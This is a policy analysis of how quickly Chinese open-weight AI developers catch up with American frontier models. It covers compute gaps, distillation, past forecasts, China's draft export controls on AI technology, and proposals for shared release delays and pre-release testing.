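A developer with a tenth of the compute does not need ten times as long to match a model. Its own supply of chips grows, and better methods make the same capability cheaper to reach. Suppose the leader trains a model with G times the compute its rival has. The rival's compute grows by a factor g each year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor a. The rival can then match the model after

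T = ln G / ln(a × g) years.

The table sets g to the world growth rate, 3.3 a year. The last column applies if distillation cuts the compute the rival needs by two-thirds.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | 10-fold shortage | 25-fold shortage | 10-fold shortage with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 17 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 7 months | 3 months |

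This is only an illustration, which leaves out experiments and assumes that the rival's compute keeps up with world growth. Export controls may prevent that. But it shows why a rival with far less compute can be only a short time behind, and why the lag grows slowly. If the shortage worsens from 10-fold to 25-fold, the lag grows by two to five months.

The value of a is very uncertain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for the highest figure in the table. A critic in the discussion below it objects that newer models often use more compute while answering, so comparing only training compute may make progress look too fast. Moonshot gives a much lower figure, saying that new designs and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

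DeepSeek's R1 is a rough check on the formula. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. R1's lag of just over four months on the Progress Index fits the faster rows of the table, but its lag was much longer on other tests.

Rivals also learn from each other's ideas. Epoch mentions a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies followed o1 with reasoning models within months. Knowing that a method works lets a developer put all its effort into it, when it might otherwise have abandoned it.

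Epoch doubts that imitation alone could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Even a company that understood a closed model perfectly on launch day would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their weights and methods. Epoch also doubts that poorer companies invent faster, since richer ones can pay more for researchers and run more experiments.

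Lambert is more impressed by the Chinese companies. He thinks they get far more out of each dollar, partly because catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method. He thinks this efficiency could even put them in the lead. Both views could be right about different periods. Imitation works well while everyone is improving known methods, but followers have nothing to copy until a leader finds the next one.

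### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training models on Claude's outputs. The practice would help companies short of compute more than it would help a leader, which has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch considers it the most convincing explanation of how such companies might keep up.

Distillation doesn't require much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller Qwen models, and Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the subject. The small models needed at least hundreds of times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on a mathematics test, but only several times less on graduate-level science questions.

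Smaller distilled versions of R1 lose more of its performance. R1 scored 97% on the mathematics test and 72% on the science questions. The distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% and 62%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 84% and 34%. Both lost more on the science questions, so a company that looked only at mathematics would underestimate the loss.

Epoch's best evidence across a wider range of tests is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company match the results of several times as much compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

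Distillation alone cannot explain K3 or K3.1 Pro. Lambert thinks it contributed at most a relatively small amount to K3, and credits Moonshot's skill with data, design and training. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before K3, so if Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's outputs, as Kratsios alleges, they could have influenced the last stages of training but hardly any of the earlier ones. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. K3.1 Pro had extra reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by its own trial and error, and Epoch says developers still need this even if they distil.

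scaling01 tried to find the effect of distillation in the speed of progress. Since about August to October 2025, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That could be when large-scale distillation began, but Chinese developers may also have started training for the skills in the index, or have benefited from the ease of following a known path. scaling01 does not consider it a particularly good estimate. The share of the catch-up that comes from distillation therefore remains unknown, and so does the number of months a developer could gain by blocking it.

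### Forecasts and what followed

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept its lead in compute. The United States has kept that lead. Chinese models did match American ones on some popular tests in 2025, but Epoch AI has found them at least four months behind on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023.

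A year later, *Keeping up with the GPTs* predicted that the gap between the countries was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making more chips. It gave no probability. K3 came out three months later and was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, which is within the usual range but near its short end. On Artificial Analysis' two indexes, K3 and K3.1 Pro came within one to three months of closed models at release, which counts against the forecast. Only eight months of the forecast period have passed, so it is too early to judge.

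CAISI drew trend lines for both countries in its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro and wrote that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, but it made no forecast. If the lines diverge, the lead in months could grow. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, by tomwong001, instead describes similar slopes and a later Chinese start, which would mean a constant lag. In July, using a changed set of tests, CAISI found a six-month lag for GLM-5.2, which gives no sign that the gap is growing.

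Lambert wrote after K3's launch that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. He also thought K3 should raise people's estimates of the chance that China would take the lead outright. K3.1 Pro fits the shorter range, since it was about two months behind at its release and three by early December on the Progress Index. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index, which is outside that range.

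scaling01's forecast of July 2026 is the most precise of these and the only one with probability ranges. It predicts when Chinese models will reach the ECI score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

| Developer | Central forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any Chinese developer, from the national trend | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 – 18 June 2027 |
| Moonshot, from its own trend | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 – 22 February 2027 |
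| Z.ai, from its own trend | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 – 21 April 2027 |

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If the model does as well on the ECI as on the Progress Index, Moonshot had roughly reached this level by then, which is about the earliest date in its own range and nearly eight weeks before the national range began. However, K3 did worse on the ECI than on the Progress Index.

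Another of scaling01's predictions was less accurate. In July, scaling01 argued that American developers were holding back a generation of much larger models, and that nobody would talk about Chinese models catching up once Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 came out. Both were out by October, when K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 53, according to Willison. If the new American models were much larger, the extra size gave them less of a lead than scaling01 expected, at least on this index.

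scaling01 also extended the trends on the Intelligence Index, where Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 and China the United States late that year. On the ECI the lines never cross. The same models thus support opposite predictions, and the choice of index matters more than any assumption about chips.

Cloutier and colleagues found that catch-up times halved with each era. If that continued, open-weight developers would need about two and a half to three months to catch up in the next era. Nobody can test this until a closed model starts that era. Dborin's half-joking forecast that the gap would close on 3 December 2026 has already failed.

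AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* focuses on how countries divide up their compute. It estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute, against 10–15% for the leading American company. In its scenario, China starts merging its resources in 2026, until one national project has 10% of the world total and the leading American project has 15–20%. The American project would then have no more than twice as much compute, which under the formula above adds only one to three months to the gap. The planned network of data centres could make such a merger easier, but Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek still train separate models.

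### How one release changes a trend line

scaling01 calculated Anthropic's trend on the ECI with and without Mythos Preview. With it, Anthropic gained 25 points a year, and without it 18.1. Moonshot gained 13.8. The gap between the two companies would therefore widen by 11.2 points a year in the first case and 4.3 in the second. One model makes the predicted widening 2.6 times as fast.

That model's score is itself uncertain. scaling01 converted it from Anthropic's own version of the index, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166.

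New releases affect the slope this much because they are at the end of the line. Suppose a company releases five models three months apart, each exactly on a trend of 15 points a year. If a sixth model comes out three months later and is five points above the trend, the best-fitting line steepens to almost 18 points a year. A model equally far above the trend in the middle of the series would hardly have changed the slope.

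Chinese releases have the same effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 200 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CAISI's scale, Digital Today reported. The American frontier had been gaining about 58 points a month, so V4's release cut China's lag by about three and a half months in one day. A forecast made the day before the release would have looked much worse for China than one made the day after.

### Points and months

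The score gap is roughly the time gap multiplied by how fast frontier scores rise. On CAISI's scale, V4 was eight months behind the frontier and 460 points below GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4's. If both countries progressed twice as fast and China stayed eight months behind, the gap would be 920 points and the odds about 200 times as high. A chart of scores would show China falling further behind, even though its lag in months hadn't changed.

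Something similar happened in late 2026. On 23 October, K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best closed model on the Intelligence Index. By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Unless Artificial Analysis changed the index in between, the score gap almost quadrupled in six weeks. The lag on the Progress Index grew only from about two months to three between 4 November and 3 December.

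Delaying a release can protect only for as long as rivals take to catch up, which is the gap in months. How much capability the delay withholds from attackers depends on the gap in scores. If limited compute widens only the score gap, waiting beyond the usual catch-up time still achieves little. Delaying until then becomes more valuable, however, because publishing early would give attackers a larger jump in capability.

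## Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

The catch-up times measured since DeepSeek's R1 all depend on Chinese developers choosing to publish their weights. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek stopped publishing, a Western release lag would provide protection for longer, even if they kept matching closed models just as quickly. They have good commercial reasons to keep publishing, and the export rules that the Chinese government proposed in October 2026 would mostly let them, though the rules would also make it easier for the government to stop a release.

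### Why they publish

In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, its founder, Yang Zhilin, thought that open weights were mainly for companies that had fallen behind, and that for a company with a leading model, "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational". *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) also quotes an interview from August 2025, a month after Moonshot published Kimi K2. By then Yang called openness partly a belief and partly a market tactic. It did not help Moonshot improve its base model, but it could bring in customers, such as a start-up that wanted to train a legal assistant on top of K2.

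Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese company 01.AI, gives a similar reason. He says Chinese companies can't win with closed models, so they share their models and learn from each other's releases, as in a study group. Both accounts describe a strategy for companies that are behind, which implies that a Chinese company might stop publishing once it takes the lead, when its weights would matter most. The nearest thing to a test so far is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to the best closed models on one popular index. Moonshot still published the weights on schedule, but it had no clear lead to protect.

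Some motives for publishing weights don't depend on being behind. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that contributing to open source "earns us respect". Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek went on to receive showed other start-ups how an open release could attract investors and staff. He also thinks a shortage of chips makes it difficult for developers to host their own models. Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that the shortage matters much, because Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese company and publishes the most models. But Alibaba long kept its largest models closed, as one would expect of a company with enough chips to host them itself.

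Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, says open models increase demand for computing, which Alibaba rents out. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, although users of its Qwen models account for only part of that growth. Start-ups need foreign customers more than Alibaba does. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese developers earn little from text services at home, so foreign demand has become their main source of growth.

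The state also encourages openness, within limits. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", and some observers took this as a promise. Webster points out that this was the first of four points in the speech and that the second concerned risk and control. Chinese sources cited by the Jamestown Foundation hope that outside developers will improve China's models, partly making up for the country's lack of hardware.

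DeepSeek is the company least likely to stop publishing weights. According to the Asia Society, it is now partly state-owned and intends to continue. Catch-up time depends on whoever publishes first, so DeepSeek could keep it short even if Moonshot and Alibaba stopped publishing theirs, provided its own models stayed near the frontier.

### Charging for open weights

Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen3.6 only through its API, as it usually did with its largest models. Webster thinks it did so for business reasons, since Alibaba has the servers to host the model and wants to sell its customers other cloud services. With Qwen3.8, Alibaba began releasing the weights of its largest models too, but it wants a share of the revenue from other companies that host them.

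Moonshot requires businesses and other large-scale users to have a commercial licence for Kimi K3 (ChinaTechNews, *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race*, 2026). Goldman Sachs analysts think other Chinese developers could follow Moonshot in charging cloud platforms, a model they call "paid weights" (Dina, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, 2026).

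These licences make it less likely that Chinese companies will stop publishing. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs about $200 million, and a start-up can't keep spending that much indefinitely on models it gives away. If hosting companies pay for the weights, Moonshot can earn money from customers it doesn't have the chips to serve itself.

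Moonshot's new licence terms have hardly lengthened the catch-up time, because an attacker can download the weights and ignore the terms. Only delaying the weights slows an attacker, and Moonshot delayed K3's by just eleven days. Alibaba's decision to keep its flagship models closed probably didn't lengthen the catch-up time much either, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were publishing strong models of their own.

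### From private talks to a draft law

In early July 2026 Reuters reported, citing three people with knowledge of the talks, that China's commerce ministry had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. According to Quartz (2026), the talks covered closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released, but there was no timetable and no certainty that the talks would lead to any action. The American think tank FDD (2026) wrote that the options included simple licences for weaker models and much closer control and monitoring of stronger ones.

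Two weeks later the Financial Times, as quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues, reported that officials were also asking whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights freely. Companies warned the officials that tighter controls could slow innovation and cause China to lose users abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

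On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. The ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

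For restricted technologies, the treatment depends on how they reach foreign users. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app, online software or a light version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Deployment on the company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
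| Other deployment on foreign servers | Export licence |
| Technology already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says companies would get the automatic licence almost immediately after filing, so the draft adds paperwork but hardly any delay for an ordinary open-weight model. The outcome is much less clear for a model like GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained for security work, because most models that can build exploits can both find flaws and generate malicious code. If officials treated it as a tool for finding flaws, Z.ai could publish it with an automatic licence, but if they treated it as a generator of malicious code, the ban would presumably apply.

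The controls don't cover a model once it is public, so officials can only stop a release beforehand. They get some warning, because since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within about a week. *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (财联社, 2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers open release and overseas licensing for some recent and forthcoming models. An account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could continue business "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

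Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after registration became compulsory. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

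The ministry will remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, its spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). This doesn't matter for open releases at the moment because of the automatic licence. Without that licence, Chinese developers would have to keep a restricted capability private until officials considered it out of date, so the rules could create a national release lag.

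### What might lead Beijing to act

Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to stop open releases for fear that dissidents could use them, though many outsiders have expected it to. Chinese platforms check their users' identities, the models come with some political censorship, and the strongest ones need expensive hardware. Anyone who used such a model to reach a large Chinese audience would probably be easy to trace.

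Cyberattacks are a more plausible reason. In August, Webster asked whether officials would accept an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, since criminals could use it against Chinese systems and China might be blamed for a disaster elsewhere. The release of GLM-5.3 soon afterward partly answered that question. The model came close to Mythos Preview in building exploits, and anyone could download it by the time the draft was out for comment, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted. Beijing either judged the risk acceptable or had not yet decided how to control it. The draft's treatment of malicious code suggests that the risk worries officials.

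Webster offers two reasons for their patience. Chinese systems were already vulnerable to well-equipped states, so another hacking tool may not change much. An attacker also needs skill and computing power, not just a model. The second reason has weakened since Epoch AI cheaply built working Firefox exploits with GLM-5.3, although Epoch's researchers had skills that many criminals lack.

A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also change officials' minds. They might not ban open weights, because they could instead order developers to filter the training data or strengthen refusals. A government that believed refusals would still work after users downloaded the weights might allow a release that a more cautious government would stop.

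Chinese experts have told Webster that American developers, who are roughly six months ahead, will probably run into new dangers first. Officials in Beijing could then block a similar Chinese model before its release. This gives those officials a reason to wait, but waiting works only if the danger appears during hosted use or testing and American companies disclose it. It would not help with a danger that appeared only after someone retrained the weights.

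Kotasthane and colleagues expect commercial reasons to matter more. They predict that restrictions will begin around late 2028, after three changes:

1. China's many AI developers shrink to between five and eight large companies that the state can coordinate.
2. Foreign customers become too dependent on Chinese cloud services to leave easily.
3. Developers elsewhere publish enough good models to hold down American companies' prices without China's help.

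They expect a gradual change, perhaps a six-month wait between a model's hosted launch and the release of its weights, or licences for models above a certain capability. Such a wait would lengthen the Chinese catch-up time by up to six months.

The first condition may matter less than they think. China had registered 820 language models by early 2026, but only a handful of companies publish near-frontier weights, and the ministry has already met with some of them. The second condition may take longer to hold than the 12 to 18 months they allow, since many users of open weights have switched model families quickly. A serious cyberattack could lead to restrictions long before any of the three conditions held.

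Kotasthane and colleagues cite solar panels as a reason for China not to restrict AI, since China never limited panel exports despite dominating the market. The comparison is less reassuring under the October draft, which would control 12 solar technologies but not the panels made with them. Officials could likewise let AI companies sell API access abroad while keeping the weights in China. The companies would keep some foreign revenue, but they would lose customers who need to run a model privately and would have to obtain enough chips to serve the rest.

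### Who would set the catch-up time instead

If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights tomorrow, Amazon would probably become the leading open-weight developer in general capability. Its model Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so withholding weights might protect for longer. Anthropic's Fable 5 had been out for 148 days when K3.1 Pro surpassed it. Ergo came out on day 175 and may not match Fable 5 at all. Without K3.1 Pro, withholding Fable 5's weights would therefore have kept its level of capability from being openly available for at least another 27 days. Other open models might have taken several months longer to reach it.

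Kotasthane and colleagues use the term "compensation delay" for the time other developers would need to replace China's releases. If this delay were only a few months, China would lose users to American companies and gain little bargaining power. If it were 12 to 18 months, countries that had built on Chinese models would have a much harder time, and Beijing could use access as leverage. They don't estimate which is more likely. Ergo's position points to the shorter delay, at least for general tasks.

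It might take longer in practice, because Thinking Machines and other American developers also build on Chinese releases. If Moonshot or Alibaba stopped publishing, these developers could keep using the old models but would not get later improvements. Meta, Nvidia and Mistral, however, might release stronger models to win the customers left behind. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

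The answer is even less certain for cyberattacks. People would still have GLM-5.3 on their computers, so a Chinese halt could delay only the open release of cyber capabilities beyond it. Ergo came out on 1 December, and no government seems to have tested its cyber capabilities yet, so there is no good estimate of when a non-Chinese developer would publish the next dangerous model. A company choosing a release lag for safety should not assume it would gain the same few months in cyber as in general capability.

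### A lag that rivals share

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American watchdog for advanced AI, funded by the industry and answerable to the US government. Developers would give it their models up to 30 days before release so it could test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Testing would be voluntary at first, but later a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. The rules would cover every frontier model, open or closed, from any country, and the watchdog could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

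Thirty days is far shorter than the time open-weight developers usually need to catch up, so the plan would not delay most capabilities by much. Its benefit would be that testers could find a dangerous model before anyone could download it. Some Chinese developers already leave part of the time needed for this testing. The American and British institutes were able to test Kimi K3 before its weights came out, though they had no power to stop the release.

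Hassabis hopes developers will see being tested as prestigious. That may appeal to a company looking for customers, and exclusion from the American market would hurt one that depends on foreign revenue. Neither incentive would stop an attacker from downloading weights published elsewhere. The Trump administration's testing framework is weaker because it is voluntary, covers closed models and does not restrict open ones after release. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions said that the framework relies on companies wanting the government's good graces and that China "doesn't care about that."

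A longer shared delay would need a rule for when the delay starts. Suppose rivals need five months to match a new closed model. If every developer promised to wait three months after launching a model before publishing its weights, rivals would publish in month eight. The leader could then get eight months of protection instead of five, but only if it kept its own weights closed that long. If it published as soon as the promise allowed, the protection would end in month three.

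Developers could avoid this by counting from the first launch of a capability anywhere. With a nine-month rule, they would all wait until nine months after that launch. A single holdout that matched the model in seven months would still reduce the protection to seven months, halving what the agreement had added. The developers would also need a shared test for whether two models had the same dangerous capability, and they would probably find it hard to agree on one, given the arguments over benchmarks.

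This version would hurt developers that are behind more than those in the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their best weights closed, whereas Moonshot would lose its main way of winning customers abroad. China would probably want something in return, such as easier access to American chips.

Violations would be easier to detect than under most arms agreements, because anyone can see when a company publishes weights, but by then it is too late to recall them. Kotasthane and colleagues contrast weights with chips, which inspectors can trace to their users. A government would have to check models before release, and China's new registration system could help it do so. These checks would not prevent anonymous leaks, and other countries could not easily tell whether a leak was deliberate.

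The United States and China have not announced any agreement about open weights. In September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. A month later, when China's commerce ministry presented its draft, it said China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading or escaping control. Even without a shared lag, if an American company discovered a new danger in a closed model, Washington could use the incident channel to warn Beijing before a Chinese developer published a similar model. But the warning might have to explain how the dangerous capability worked, which Washington may not want to tell a rival.
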